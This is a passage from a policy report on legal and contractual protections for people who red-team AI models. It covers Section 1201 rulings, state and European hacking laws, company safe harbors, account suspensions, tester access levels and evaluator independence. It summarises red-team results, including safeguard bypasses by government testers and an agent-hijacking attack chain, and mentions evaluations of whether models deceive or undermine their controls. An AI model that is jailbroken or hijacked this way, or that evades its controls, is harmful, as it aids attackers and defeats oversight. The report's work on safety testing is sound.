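Supporters nevertheless treated the refusal as a partial success. In *A Partial Victory for AI Researchers*, HackerOne's chief legal and policy officer, Cohen, argued that the ruling had reduced the legal risk. Perlmutter noted that an exemption could have implied that similar tests outside its terms were illegal, which might have harmed people it did not cover. Suzy Wilson, the Office's general counsel, said that the decision was not a judgment on the policy behind the research, which "simply is not within the scope of 1201", according to IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024).

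The protection is still limited. Perlmutter was giving an agency's view based on a thin record, and a judge could disagree. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office* warns that breaking encryption for AI research unrelated to security probably remains illegal, and that hacking law still applies. The decision offers some reassurance to researchers who only send prompts, but not to those who take apart an encrypted app to study the model inside it.

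Perlmutter invited researchers to try again in the next round if they had better evidence, and that round is now under way. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle*, the Office has sorted the petitions for new or expanded exemptions into ten classes. Supporters' evidence is due on 7 December 2026, opponents' comments in February 2027 and replies in March. Gayed (2026), in *The Copyright Office Renewed Every Repair Exemption but One*, puts the number of these petitions at 25. Gayed mentions captioning, disc playback, smart televisions, video games and repair but not AI red teaming, though the article is written for investors and does not describe every class. The Office intends to renew the existing security research exemption, which would then run until October 2030.

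Asking again would take a lot of work. The Engelberg Center's *Unbalanced Interests*, a report from New York University's law school, describes dozens of organisations spending thousands of hours in 2023 and 2024 on requests to do things that were otherwise legal. Successful petitioners must also seek renewal every three years. Perlmutter thought Section 1201 probably did not apply to these tests anyway, so researchers might reasonably put their effort elsewhere.

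### What the new state AI laws leave out

Congress could protect AI researchers directly, as Perlmutter suggested, and states could do so through their own laws. In *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (August 2026), disclose.io, a project that campaigns for legal protection of researchers, reviewed ten measures on advanced AI in seven states. Four had become law, in California, Illinois, New York and Connecticut. None created a new offence for researchers, but none contained a safe harbor for good-faith security research done with the help of an AI model.

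The measures require large developers, for example, to publish safety plans, assess the risk of catastrophes and report serious incidents. Most set a very high threshold for a catastrophe. In California's law and others modelled on it, the threshold is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, which no authorised security test would approach. The project argues that the effect on researchers is indirect. A developer with a legal duty to reduce the risk of cyberattacks has another reason to refuse any request that looks like part of one, and most of the measures give it no reason to check whether the person asking has permission.

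disclose.io presents this as an inference, and it concedes that AI companies were refusing such requests before anyone drafted these bills. Its concern is mostly with professionals who use a model to test something else. But someone testing the model's own safeguards sends similar requests and can trigger the same defences, so the argument extends to them.

A law's wording can reduce the problem. Connecticut's law defines a cyberattack as access "without authorization" or beyond the permission granted, so a test that the system's owner has approved doesn't count. Michigan's bill refers to any cyberattack "conducted by or assisted by" a model and does not mention permission. But even Connecticut's law only identifies the risks a developer should plan for, and doesn't stop the developer from treating an approved test as misuse and closing the researcher's account.

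### Britain and the rest of Europe

In the United Kingdom, the Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes it an offence to use a computer to access a program or data knowing that the access is unauthorised. A person who does not control the system needs consent for access "of the kind in question" from somebody who does. The company's permission therefore matters more than it does under *Van Buren*. Arguably, a customer with consent to chat with a model may not have consent to attack it, although it is far from clear that a British court would treat an ordinary prompt as unauthorised access.

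The Act, written before most people had internet access, made no exception for research in the public interest. Security firms have campaigned for one for years. In December 2025 Dan Jarvis, then security minister, said the government was considering a statutory defence for researchers who find and report vulnerabilities within set limits. Such a defence would be stronger than the American charging policy because a defendant could rely on it in court, but the minister's statement does not itself give researchers that protection.

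Some European countries have gone further. Since 2023, Belgium has protected people who look for vulnerabilities without the owner's permission if they act without intent to harm, do no more than necessary, report promptly to the owner and the national cybersecurity centre, and do not publish without the centre's agreement. Portugal amended its cybercrime law in December 2025 to exempt researchers on similar terms, including a ban on disrupting services or seeking payment beyond their normal professional earnings. Latvia's defence ministry consulted until 28 August 2026 on legal conditions for good-faith research, according to *Policy Pulse*.

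Legislators wrote these rules for conventional software. The European Union's main cybersecurity directive defines a vulnerability as a weakness in a product or service that a cyber threat can exploit. A jailbreak that helps someone write malicious software might qualify, but a model's tendency to give bad medical advice probably would not. A researcher would also have to consider the law where the AI company is based, since Belgian protection from prosecution does not stop an American company from suing in the United States.

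Since August 2026, courts and prosecutors in one EU country have been able to order service providers in another to hand over electronic evidence. *Policy Pulse* points out that a vulnerability report can become evidence in a criminal case, and that the new rules contain no safe harbor for its author.

### How much research does this deter?

Researchers can point to suspensions, but legal action against people who test AI models is much harder to find. In the 2024 proceeding, the U.S. Copyright Office saw no sign that AI companies had used Section 1201 to deter researchers, and the supporters could not name a study that anyone had abandoned because of it. The nearest thing to legal action in the record was a February 2024 court filing in which OpenAI, defending itself against a copyright infringement suit by The New York Times, accused the newspaper of hacking its products. The newspaper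 had prompted ChatGPT to reproduce its articles. OpenAI did not clearly link the accusation to Section 1201.

The Hacking Policy Council and Joint Academic Researchers (2024) said that the technical barriers were "not theoretical" and cited cases in which researchers had encountered them. Those cases are evidence that the barriers inconvenienced researchers, but they don't show whether the threat of a lawsuit changed anyone's plans. Several academics said that the law discouraged them, apart from the risk to their accounts. NTIA believed them, but Perlmutter found their statements too vague. The statements came from people asking for an exemption, which is a reason for caution, but researchers who drop an idea after talking to a lawyer seldom publish anything about it. The Office would have needed a survey or examples of abandoned projects to measure the law's effect.

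The evidence that suspensions change research is firmer. *Masterkey*, a study of jailbreaks cited in the proceeding, tested OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and the chatbots of Microsoft and Google without reporting any trouble. It left Ernie, a chatbot from the Chinese company Baidu, out of its main experiments and ran only a small test on it, partly because Ernie worked best in Chinese and partly because repeated failed jailbreaks got the researchers' accounts suspended. A company that suspends testers quickly may therefore face less public criticism than a more tolerant competitor, even if its safeguards are worse.

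Fear of suspension may also push researchers towards different models. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, a 2024 paper by Longpre and colleagues, argued that independent testing was concentrated on Meta's open models because researchers could run them without risking an account. Researchers also choose open models for other reasons, such as cost and the chance to look inside them, so fear of suspension explains only part of this. Many people have also published jailbreaks of leading hosted models without reported penalty. The risk probably matters most to researchers who have no university or employer to defend them, or who depend on the same account for other work.

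Changing the law would therefore solve only part of the problem. Longpre and colleagues, who want legal protection for researchers, acknowledged that it would not stop companies from suspending accounts. A company's promise not to sue is likewise of limited use unless the company also agrees to leave the researcher's account open.

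## What does a safe harbor protect, and what does it leave out?

A safe harbor is a company's promise not to punish good-faith research done within stated rules. In software security, it is mainly a promise not to sue. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) argued that people who test AI models also need a promise that the company won't suspend their accounts for such research. They adapted the idea from a 2022 proposal by the Knight First Amendment Institute to protect researchers who study social media.

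### Two promises and the duties that come with them

Under the legal safe harbor, a company agrees not to threaten or sue anyone who does good-faith research within its disclosure rules. It treats the research as authorised under US hacking law, makes no claim under the law on digital locks, and waives any of its own terms that would forbid the research. If somebody else sues the researcher, the company takes steps to make it known that the research was done in good faith.

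The technical safe harbor protects researchers' accounts. The company makes "all reasonable efforts" not to penalise accounts used for good-faith research, hears appeals through a transparent process, and restores any account it has wrongly restricted. It also offers a research access programme with independent review of proposals and agrees not to limit research merely because the results may be against its interests.

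In return, researchers accept duties, most of them taken from software security. They test only the systems the company has listed and promptly report what they find. They keep the details private for an agreed period, usually 90 days, and avoid disrupting the service. If a test exposes other people's data, they stop, report it and delete their copies. The proposal differs from software practice mainly in scope. It covers any behaviour the company's usage policy forbids, so research into hate speech or dangerous advice gets the same protection as research into a stolen password.

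The signatories of an open letter asked companies to adopt these protections voluntarily. They also called for fairer access to models, according to ARVA, the AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance, which helped write the letter. Twenty-three people wrote the paper, and they had a stake in the result because they tested models themselves. Midjourney had banned one of them, the artist Reid Southen.

### What seven developers promised in 2024

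The same paper compared the policies of Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Inflection, Meta, Midjourney and OpenAI. Several of the companies offered safe harbors, but these generally covered only traditional security problems, such as a flaw that lets someone into another person's account. People who tested for jailbreaks usually had no promise of protection.

Meta and Anthropic also reserved "final and sole discretion for whether you are acting in good faith". Such a clause makes the promise least reliable when a researcher's findings embarrass the company, which is when the researcher most needs protection.

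Two companies went further than the rest. Cohere permitted "intentional stress testing of the API and adversarial attacks" (the API is the interface through which other programs use its model). But a companion article, *A safe harbor for AI evaluation and red teaming*, notes that Cohere made no explicit legal promise. OpenAI extended its safe harbor to "academic model safety research" after reading an early draft of the proposal, but left the exact scope unclear.

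Protection for accounts was weaker. Longpre and colleagues found evidence of an appeals process at only three of the seven companies: OpenAI, Inflection and Midjourney. They knew of suspensions during public interest research at those three and at Anthropic, with Midjourney suspending the most. They withheld most of the details to protect the researchers' anonymity, so outsiders can't check how many suspensions there were or whether each was unjustified. Having an appeals process did not stop Midjourney from repeatedly banning one tester, Southen.

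A year later, little had changed overall. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) found that no major developer offered comprehensive protection for outside testing.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI have promised since

Anthropic's bug bounty rules, dated May 2026, still contain the "final and sole discretion" clause. The company adds that it will generally presume good faith if a researcher follows the rules. That offers some reassurance, but it is weak protection in a dispute because the company can withdraw the presumption.

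The rules put jailbreaks out of scope and give a separate email address for reporting them. Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, last updated in February 2025, likewise excludes "red-teaming, adversarial testing of our models" while welcoming reports of jailbreaks. Its promise not to sue covers research done "in accordance with this Policy", so it is unclear whether someone who reports a jailbreak is protected. A lawsuit over such a report seems unlikely, but the text does not rule it out. Neither document includes a promise to keep a researcher's account open.

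OpenAI's position was clearer in July 2024, when its bounty rules excluded jailbreaks from rewards but expressly promised safe harbor for "model issues research". The rules also stated that testing within them was authorised and that they took precedence over any conflicting agreement. This solved the problem of a usage policy forbidding research the company wanted.

In March 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced a Safety Bug Bounty for problems such as hidden instructions that hijack an AI agent. The announcement leaves jailbreaks to occasional private campaigns and does not promise safe harbor. The company's disclosure page refers researchers to the bounty rules for the terms. Researchers may therefore have to read several documents to find out whether a test is protected, and the answer can depend on which programme covers the test.

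### HackerOne's text, clause by clause

HackerOne published the AI version of its standard promise, the Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor, on 20 January 2026. A company can adopt the text as it stands instead of writing its own. Ilona Cohen of HackerOne told CyberScoop that the Justice Department's charging policy "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research" (*HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*).

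HackerOne's *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement* protects good-faith testing for "a potential flaw, vulnerability, or unintended outcome". "Unintended outcome" includes biased or dangerous answers that would not normally count as security vulnerabilities. To act in good faith, the tester must try to avoid harm and must use the results primarily to improve the security or safety of the system or its users. Refusing to hand over findings without payment, or copying a model to build a competing product, may count as bad faith.

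HackerOne's older text for security research covers people who access a computer "solely" for testing. The AI text drops that word, which helps a student or journalist who also hopes to earn a degree or publish a story from the work. But the requirement about how the results are used could exclude some valuable research. Southen's tests of whether Midjourney copied films mainly served artists and film studios, and they would be hard to describe as improving the safety of Midjourney or its users.

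**Terms of service.** The company waives, "on a limited basis", any rule in its terms or usage policy that would interfere with good-faith research. This removes the usual ground for a breach of contract claim. It also gives a researcher suspended under such a rule a good argument that the company had waived it. But the text does not require the company to keep an account open, reopen one or hear an appeal.

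The company agrees not to sue the researcher, including for bypassing technical protections, and not to "report" them. The 2024 proposal did not include the promise not to report, which could matter a good deal to someone whose prompts look like preparations for a crime. If another party sues, the company will take steps to make the researcher's good faith known, but only if the researcher asks and the company has the information.

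The safe harbor covers only systems that the adopting company owns or controls. Suppose a start-up builds a tutoring app on another company's model and adopts the safe harbor. The start-up can't promise anything on behalf of the model's maker, which may also notice a researcher's suspicious prompts and act on them. The researcher would need a promise from both companies.

The text also protects only research "reported to us while this program is active", so someone who publishes without reporting is not protected. It is less clear whether a researcher who finds no flaw is protected, but sending the company a short account of the negative result would be a sensible precaution.

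The statement doesn't specify who decides whether research was done in good faith. HackerOne's guidance to its customers fills part of this gap. It advises that a company should not decide alone, that the two sides should try to agree and otherwise look to best practice, and that a company may not withdraw protection retroactively. This is much better than leaving the decision entirely to the company, but the guidance doesn't appoint anyone to settle a dispute when the two sides interpret best practice differently.

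HackerOne says its text follows recommendations that include a June 2024 policy memo, *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* (Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre, 2024). The memo opens with the complaint that AI companies implicitly threaten to ban researchers who demonstrate safety flaws. HackerOne adopted most of the 2024 proposal's legal protections but left out its protections against bans.

### Who has adopted it

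HackerOne (2026) named no adopters when it launched its AI safe harbor, and no leading AI developer appears to have announced adopting it since. HackerOne switches on its older safe harbor by default for every new programme, but customers have to opt in to the AI version, and only HackerOne's staff can then switch it off.

In May 2026, the HackerOne entry for Anthropic's bug bounty did not show the AI safe harbor as adopted. A separate disclosure programme, which Anthropic closed to new reports around that time, had the older safe harbor switched on, but its rules let Anthropic alone decide whether a researcher had acted in good faith, contrary to HackerOne's guidance. Researchers should therefore read a programme's own rules even if it displays the HackerOne badge.

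IBM (2025) has its own safe harbor policy, but it protects the investigation of "a security flaw or vulnerability", so a study of biased answers would probably fall outside it. A company can evidently be open about its models without promising much to the people who test them. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers on how much they disclose about their models and practices, and IBM came first with 95 out of 100, while Midjourney scored 14.

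### A student loses an account

Suppose a chemistry student wants to test whether a chatbot will give dangerous answers about toxic substances. The student writes a short plan, opens an ordinary account and sends 200 requests over a weekend, some using published jailbreaks. The chatbot answers several that it should have refused. An automatic system then closes the account for seeking weapons information, and the student appeals.

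The system may well have worked as intended, since its only input was the requests. The appeal is the first chance anyone has to consider the plan, the student's identity and what the student did with the answers.

Anthropic's bounty rules would not help the student much. The test is out of scope, the company alone decides whether the student acted in good faith, and the rules contain no commitment about the account. The student could email the findings to the address for reporting jailbreaks and hope that this counts in the appeal.

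OpenAI's rules of July 2024 would have given the student more protection. In them, OpenAI promised safe harbor for research on model issues and stated that the bounty rules overrode conflicting agreements. The student could have used both points as a strong answer to an accusation of breaking the usage policy. But the student would still have had to argue that permission to test implies permission to keep the account, which OpenAI had not quite promised.

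If the chatbot's maker had adopted HackerOne's text, the student would not have to worry about the company suing them, or about it reporting them to the police if it accepted that the test was in good faith. To qualify, the student should send in the findings at once instead of waiting for the appeal. Even then, the company could accept everything the student said and keep the account closed without breaking its promise.

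Only the full 2024 proposal deals with the student's immediate problem. It would require the company to hear the appeal through a transparent process and to restore the account if the company found the research was in good faith, but it sets no deadline. Mozilla's *External researcher access to closed foundation models* (2024) recommended fast-track appeals for researchers, which would matter to a student whose thesis is due in a month.

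The student might also fail a test of good faith, whatever their motive. Anthropic tells researchers not to exploit a flaw beyond what is "minimally required" to prove that it exists. But proving a jailbreak takes repeated attempts, and OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty requires some attacks on agents to succeed at least half the time. A reviewer who applied Anthropic's rule strictly could treat the student's 200 requests as excessive, even though they were the evidence of the flaw. Companies could avoid this by stating how many attempts they expect.

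The student could have applied for permission first. OpenAI asks applicants to its bounty for biological risks for their name, affiliation and experience, and those it accepts sign a non-disclosure agreement. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* is for finding universal jailbreaks. Either program might suit a professional tester, but a student's research on ordinary chemistry questions may fall outside their scope, and a non-disclosure agreement could prevent the student from publishing the thesis.

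A recent suspension suggests how such an appeal can go. On 23 October 2026, OpenAI closed the account of a security researcher known as @log4j, which held about $500 in credit, for "Cyber Abuse", according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *禁令解封！拆自家电视被封号，11天后OpenAI低头道歉，Anthropic不听* (2026). The researcher had been using OpenAI's tools to take apart the software of their own Samsung television. Eleven days later, OpenAI restored the account, apologised and wrote that it had "incorrectly deactivated" it. Puri (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic AI Tools Restrict Users Trying to Remove Surveillance Ads* that OpenAI described blocks of this kind as accidental.

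The parallel is imperfect because this researcher was using a model to study a television, not testing the model's safeguards. The researcher was also well known, and the suspension caused a public argument in which an OpenAI employee called such blocks a mistake. It is hard to know how much the publicity helped, but an unknown student could not count on it. A promised appeals process would make the outcome depend less on publicity.

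### People who only claim to be researchers

The main objection to safe harbors is that criminals will claim to be researchers. Longpre and colleagues accept that the central difficulty of the technical safe harbor is telling the two apart without burdening the company much. They offer several replies, which make a stronger case for protecting researchers from lawsuits than for protecting their accounts from suspension.

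A safe harbor can be based on conduct, judged after the fact, so that it protects only people who followed the rules, whatever they call themselves. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), which calls for legal and technical protection, also rejects blanket immunity and would require researchers to show that they met the conditions. A company that has promised not to sue good-faith researchers can still sue a fraudster who extracts instructions for an attack and sells them. The company therefore gives up very little by making the legal promise, and a criminal seems to gain little from it.

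Account access is harder to protect because a user may do harm before the company can judge whether they are a researcher. The technical safe harbor doesn't require the company to leave a suspicious account open while it investigates, which could let a poisoner get the remaining answers they need. The company can suspend the account first, review the case quickly and restore access if the person turns out to be a researcher. It can also leave the account open and keep blocking dangerous answers. Honest researchers lose some time, which seems fair where the answers could help someone kill people. The delay is harder to justify for research into biased or offensive answers, where wrongly restoring an account can do less damage.

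The duty to report also makes false claims less attractive. An attacker who wants protection has to tell the company how the jailbreak works, and the company can then try to block it. An attacker with several jailbreaks could report one and keep the others, so the duty doesn't solve the problem, but even a dishonest claim gives the company useful information.

Registration lets the company identify testers in advance. Anthropic's bounty, for example, requires testers to open accounts with an email address issued by HackerOne and to mark their requests with their HackerOne name, so staff can distinguish a registered tester's odd traffic from a stranger's. But registering with an email address proves little about a person's motives, and stricter checks tend to favour people affiliated with a university or employer. Registration can also spoil some tests, because a researcher using an account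 already marked as friendly can't find out whether the company would catch an unknown attacker.

Longpre and colleagues also proposed that universities, government bodies or non-profits decide who gets access. Each organisation would approve its own researchers, give them traceable access keys and take responsibility for any misuse. Meta had already let the University of Michigan act as intermediary for research on its social media data. Using an intermediary takes the decision away from a company that may prefer researchers friendly to it, and a university is better placed to check that an applicant is a student.

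The weakness, acknowledged in the proposal, is that companies might choose very few partners or exclude their critics. An organisation that is responsible for misuse also has a reason to reject riskier projects, which may be the most valuable. Someone outside any partner organisation, like Southen, would still need a way to appeal. Independent review is therefore more useful alongside an open appeals process than in place of one.

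Together, these replies almost completely answer the objection to a legal safe harbor. They also support a right to appeal and to get an account back. They don't support a promise by companies never to suspend a researcher, at least for work on the most dangerous subjects, and the 2024 proposal did not include one.

### What a company's promise can't cover

A company can give up its own right to sue, but it can't bind prosecutors. Its statement that it authorised a test would help a defendant accused of hacking, but not one accused of producing illegal material. Producing some images can be a crime whatever the tester's purpose. Longpre and colleagues recommended that governments issue guidance on this kind of testing and, where appropriate, create safe harbors for it, because a company can't grant that protection by contract.

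A safe harbor is also a voluntary promise that the company can change. Anthropic's rules can change at any time, but vulnerabilities disclosed before a change stay under the old terms. A researcher who has finished a test but not yet reported it has no assurance that the old terms will apply, which is another reason to report early.

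## How much access do outside testers need, and who gets it?

A safe harbor protects the access a researcher already has but doesn't add to it. Anyone with an ordinary account can show that a chatbot's safeguards sometimes fail. To find out why they fail, or what the model could do without them, a tester needs deeper access that only the company can provide. Companies have given this access mainly to government institutes and a few specialist organisations.

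### What each level of access adds

When a chatbot refuses to explain how to make a dangerous substance, a tester with an ordinary account can't tell whether the model declined to answer, a classifier blocked the request, or the model doesn't know. Testing this way does show what the public could get from the finished product with every safeguard on. But the tester has to wait until the product is on sale, and limits on the number of requests may leave too few results for a firm conclusion.

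Testers can make many more attempts if the company agrees not to suspend their research accounts, which matters because some failures are rare. If the company closes a tester's account after 100 tries, the tester has about a 90% chance of missing a dangerous answer that the model gives once in a thousand tries. A tester with a protected account can also develop an attack over several weeks, as a criminal with a supply of new accounts might.

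Testers can find out what information a model can provide by using a version without safeguards. Developers call this a "helpful-only" model because it hasn't been trained to refuse. If it can't explain how to make a dangerous substance, a jailbreak of the ordinary model would probably do little harm. If it can, only the safeguards prevent the ordinary model from giving users that explanation. The company can also switch off classifiers during a test so that the tester can examine each layer of safeguards separately. Some security professionals also get less restricted models, but they use them to defend other systems.

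The classifiers' signals and the model's reasoning help explain individual results. Many models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and these may show that the model had the answer but left it out of its response. The classifiers' signals show whether they also flagged the request. If they didn't, a prompt that gets the model to answer may not be blocked. If the company also reveals the probability that the model assigned to each possible next word, testers can calculate how likely a particular answer is instead of asking a thousand times and counting.

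The deepest level is access to the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds. With this access, a tester can examine the calculations inside the model, alter them, or train the model further to bring out abilities that no prompt revealed. The company can provide this access without handing over a copy of the weights. It can keep them on its own servers and let the tester run certain operations on them, or it can invite the tester to its offices.

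*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides these options into three groups. With black-box access, a tester can only send requests and read the responses, even if the model is helpful-only. Grey-box access reveals some of the model's internals, and white-box access reveals all of them. The paper suggests that black-box access may be enough for a minor update, while a model with a large jump in abilities may call for white-box access.

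Researchers studying jailbreaks of a hosted model usually don't need access to its weights, because an attacker can't alter a model they can't download. Weight access is more useful for finding out whether a model has hidden abilities, or for testing a model the company plans to release for download.

Testers also need time. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests whether models deceive people, had less than a week to evaluate Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. In that time, testers can find obvious weaknesses with existing methods, but they usually can't design new tests or repeat ones that failed. A longer period may delay the release, and the company may change the model so much in the meantime that the results no longer apply to the released version.

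Companies also differ in how much they disclose about their own tests. OpenAI once told METR, a non-profit that measures what AI models can do, only that its internal results did not contradict METR's findings. A company could instead share its full reports and transcripts, which would let outsiders judge the quality of its tests.

### What deeper access found

OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes testing with deep access in unusual detail. In May 2025, AISI began testing OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse, including those in GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent, which OpenAI released that summer. OpenAI provided helpful-only models, prototypes of its safeguards, its internal policy on biological misuse, and the written reasoning of the AI systems that monitor conversations. It also switched off the system that bans accounts. AISI looked for universal jailbreaks, OpenAI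 strengthened the safeguards, and AISI tried again. The two teams met about once a week.

AISI wrote more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. In response, OpenAI changed parts of the product, corrected how it enforced its policies, and trained some classifiers further. By testing the whole product as well as the model, AISI also found configuration mistakes that let harmful material through without triggering any check.

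It is hard to know how many of these flaws the AI Security Institute (AISI) would have found from ordinary accounts, because nobody ran that comparison. AISI credits the access, writing in *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* that its evaluations benefited from non-public tools and details of the safeguards. OpenAI acknowledged that some of the failures would be much harder for a real attacker to find. They are still worth fixing, because there are many more attackers than government testers, and attackers can keep trying for years. Deep access partly makes up for the testers' smaller numbers and limited time.

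The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) needed less help from the company. Early access to ChatGPT Agent, which can operate a computer for its user, helped the CAISI team understand how the system worked. The team then attacked the released product and found two security flaws that at first seemed useless to an attacker because of other protections. It combined the flaws with an attack that hijacks the AI agent, and got past those protections in about half of its attempts. An attacker could have controlled the computer systems the agent could reach in that session and impersonated the user on websites where they had logged in. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

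CAISI's result seems to have depended more on combining two kinds of expertise than on access to the model's internals. CyberScoop reports that Anthropic also gave both governments' testers access to Claude at several stages of development, and to its classifier system.

Results like these go out of date quickly. OpenAI reported that, towards the end of the 2025 work, AISI needed sophisticated techniques to get past all the biological safeguards and set off many warnings while developing them. AISI's six-hour jailbreak of GPT-5.5 the following spring targeted cybersecurity safeguards, so it doesn't show that the biological ones had weakened. But AISI couldn't verify the fix for that jailbreak, which is a reason to let testers keep their access until after a fix is made.

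A tester with deep access may also learn more than they can publish. In November 2026, METR used Anthropic's internal data to estimate how fast the company's models were improving. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying the evidence could help other developers move faster.

### Testing without asking

In spring 2026, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates on behalf of Congress, tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok without telling the companies. GAO reported in *Artificial Intelligence*, released that November, that two of the four produced information for an attack meant to cause mass casualties, and the other two did so for an attack on the electrical grid. Each took less than 12 hours. Every platform's safeguards reacted in some way, for example by refusing, removing information or suspending an account, but the investigators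 got past them with common techniques.

GAO used research, surveillance and interviews with experts to check whether the plans were feasible. The information in them was not new, but GAO concluded that the chatbots had assembled it in hours instead of weeks or months. GAO did not publish which platform had produced which plan.

The investigators posed as ordinary people who knew little about AI, according to *AI Safety Can Be Lied To* (2026), in which Brinsa, a consultant who writes about chatbot failures, describes the full report. They began with prompts from published research. When these failed on all four platforms, they improvised. One company suspended the covert account, but only after testing ended.

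GAO could therefore observe whether the company would stop an attacker in time, which AISI could not observe directly in 2025. OpenAI had switched off bans for AISI, so AISI had to infer from the number of warnings that a real attacker would probably lose their account. GAO's experience shows that a suspension can come too late. But the two tests covered different subjects, and a company may watch more closely for biological weapons than for the attacks GAO asked about.

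GAO could not tell from an ordinary account why the safeguards had failed. Brinsa reports that OpenAI told GAO it had reviewed 325 of ChatGPT's responses and found three that fell short of its current policy. GAO and OpenAI could both be right, because a user can build a dangerous plan from answers that each look acceptable. A tester who could see the classifiers' signals might be able to tell whether the classifiers were judging each answer separately or the conversation as a whole.

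Few private researchers could safely copy GAO's method, because they would be breaking the usage policy without a government agency's standing to help them if the company objected. Competitions are another way to involve more people. *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, from the US centre CAISI, describes a contest CAISI worked on with the company Gray Swan and others, in which participants developed new attacks against AI agents.

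### Who chooses the testers

The company usually decides whom to invite for deeper access, and when. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says its members use outside assessments "where appropriate" to confirm their own results, add independent methods or bring in missing expertise. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) objects that claims about AI safety rely entirely on tests by the companies or by assessors they chose. GAO's report, published two months later, is an exception.

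In September 2026, Anthropic pledged to let independent evaluators work inside the company with the same access as its employees. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then promised to do the same, according to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Later that month, OpenAI published a list of four areas it wanted outsiders to assess and seven principles for their work. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the principles included giving the company time to fix problems before publication.

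That November, OpenAI named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as its first four assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo is sending six people for four months to investigate whether models try to undermine the controls on them. Transluce, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, will spend six weeks on site reviewing OpenAI's own tests for behaviour such as deception, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

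Many safety researchers said the programme fell far short of Altman's promise, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Mowshowitz agreed, but welcomed the choice of assessors and noted that OpenAI had invited them voluntarily.

A team with a narrow question may not need to see everything an employee sees. But a company that sets the limits can also steer testers away from its weakest areas. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls it essential that OpenAI agreed to let Apollo publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. Readers can then judge what the testers could not check. Assessors also need staff to speak to them openly, which may be harder since OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers that October in a dispute partly about contacts with METR.

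### The evaluators' own standard

Evaluators have also tried to set terms themselves. In December 2025 the AI Evaluator Forum, a network that Transluce founded and chairs, published AEF-1, a standard that sets minimum conditions for independent evaluations and includes a checklist (Transluce, *Governance*). Early adopters include METR, Transluce and SecureBio.

AEF-1 requires that the company being tested has no organisational or financial control over the evaluator. The evaluator must disclose conflicts of interest, including whether anyone working on the evaluation also works for the company or a direct competitor. The company must provide "sufficient technical access to assess the specific system characteristics being evaluated". This sensibly ties access to the question under study, but Charnock and colleagues point out that it doesn't specify when a tester needs which kind of access,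 so an evaluator and a company could easily disagree about what is sufficient.

Bak-Coleman (2026) argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that the rules on independence also have gaps. The employment question covers only people who work for the evaluator and the AI company at the same time, so it misses someone who left the company last month or hopes to join it. During METR's November assessment of Anthropic, one evaluator was discussing a job with the company, and METR could still correctly answer "No". METR disclosed this conflict itself, but the checklist did not cover it. By comparison, the journal *PNAS* asks authors about competing interests from the previous 48 months.

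AEF-1 also doesn't expressly prohibit a competitor from controlling an evaluator, though the evaluator would have to disclose any stake the competitor held. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in 2025, and Goodfire is now assessing OpenAI. Bak-Coleman found no public evidence about whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire.

These gaps would be fairly easy to close with a few more questions. An evaluator's hope of being invited back is harder to deal with. An organisation that writes a harsh report could lose access to the next model, and with it much of its work. Bak-Coleman argues that AEF-1 cannot address this pressure. No evidence has emerged that the pressure has changed a particular finding, but its effect would be hard to detect, since an evaluator might choose a less awkward question.

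In September 2026, more than 100 people signed an open letter asking for stronger terms for evaluators who work inside companies. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) calls for access equal to that of highly privileged employees, limits on non-disclosure agreements, and protection from retaliation, including lawsuits. It also calls for funding that would continue after an unflattering report. Several signatories run organisations that would benefit from more of this work. Even these terms would not require a company to invite the same evaluator back.

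### What the EU's Code of Practice requires

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, goes further than the company policies described so far. The European Commission says the safety chapter applies only to the few companies that make the most advanced models. Signing is voluntary, and companies may show in other ways that they comply with the EU's AI Act, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The Commission's powers to enforce the Act's rules on these models were due to begin in August 2026.

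Companies that sign the Code agree to have qualified independent evaluators test a new model as part of their assessment before release. Companies must give the evaluators adequate access, information, time and computing power. Depending on the risk, access may include a helpful-only version, the model's reasoning and some of its internals. The Code suggests at least 20 business days for most tests, about four times as long as the evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had. Companies may not store or analyse the test inputs or the model's answers without the evaluators' express permission.

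There are two exceptions. A company doesn't need outside evaluators for a model that counts as similar to, or safer than, one already assessed. It can also go ahead without them if it searched early and found nobody qualified, but it must then account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

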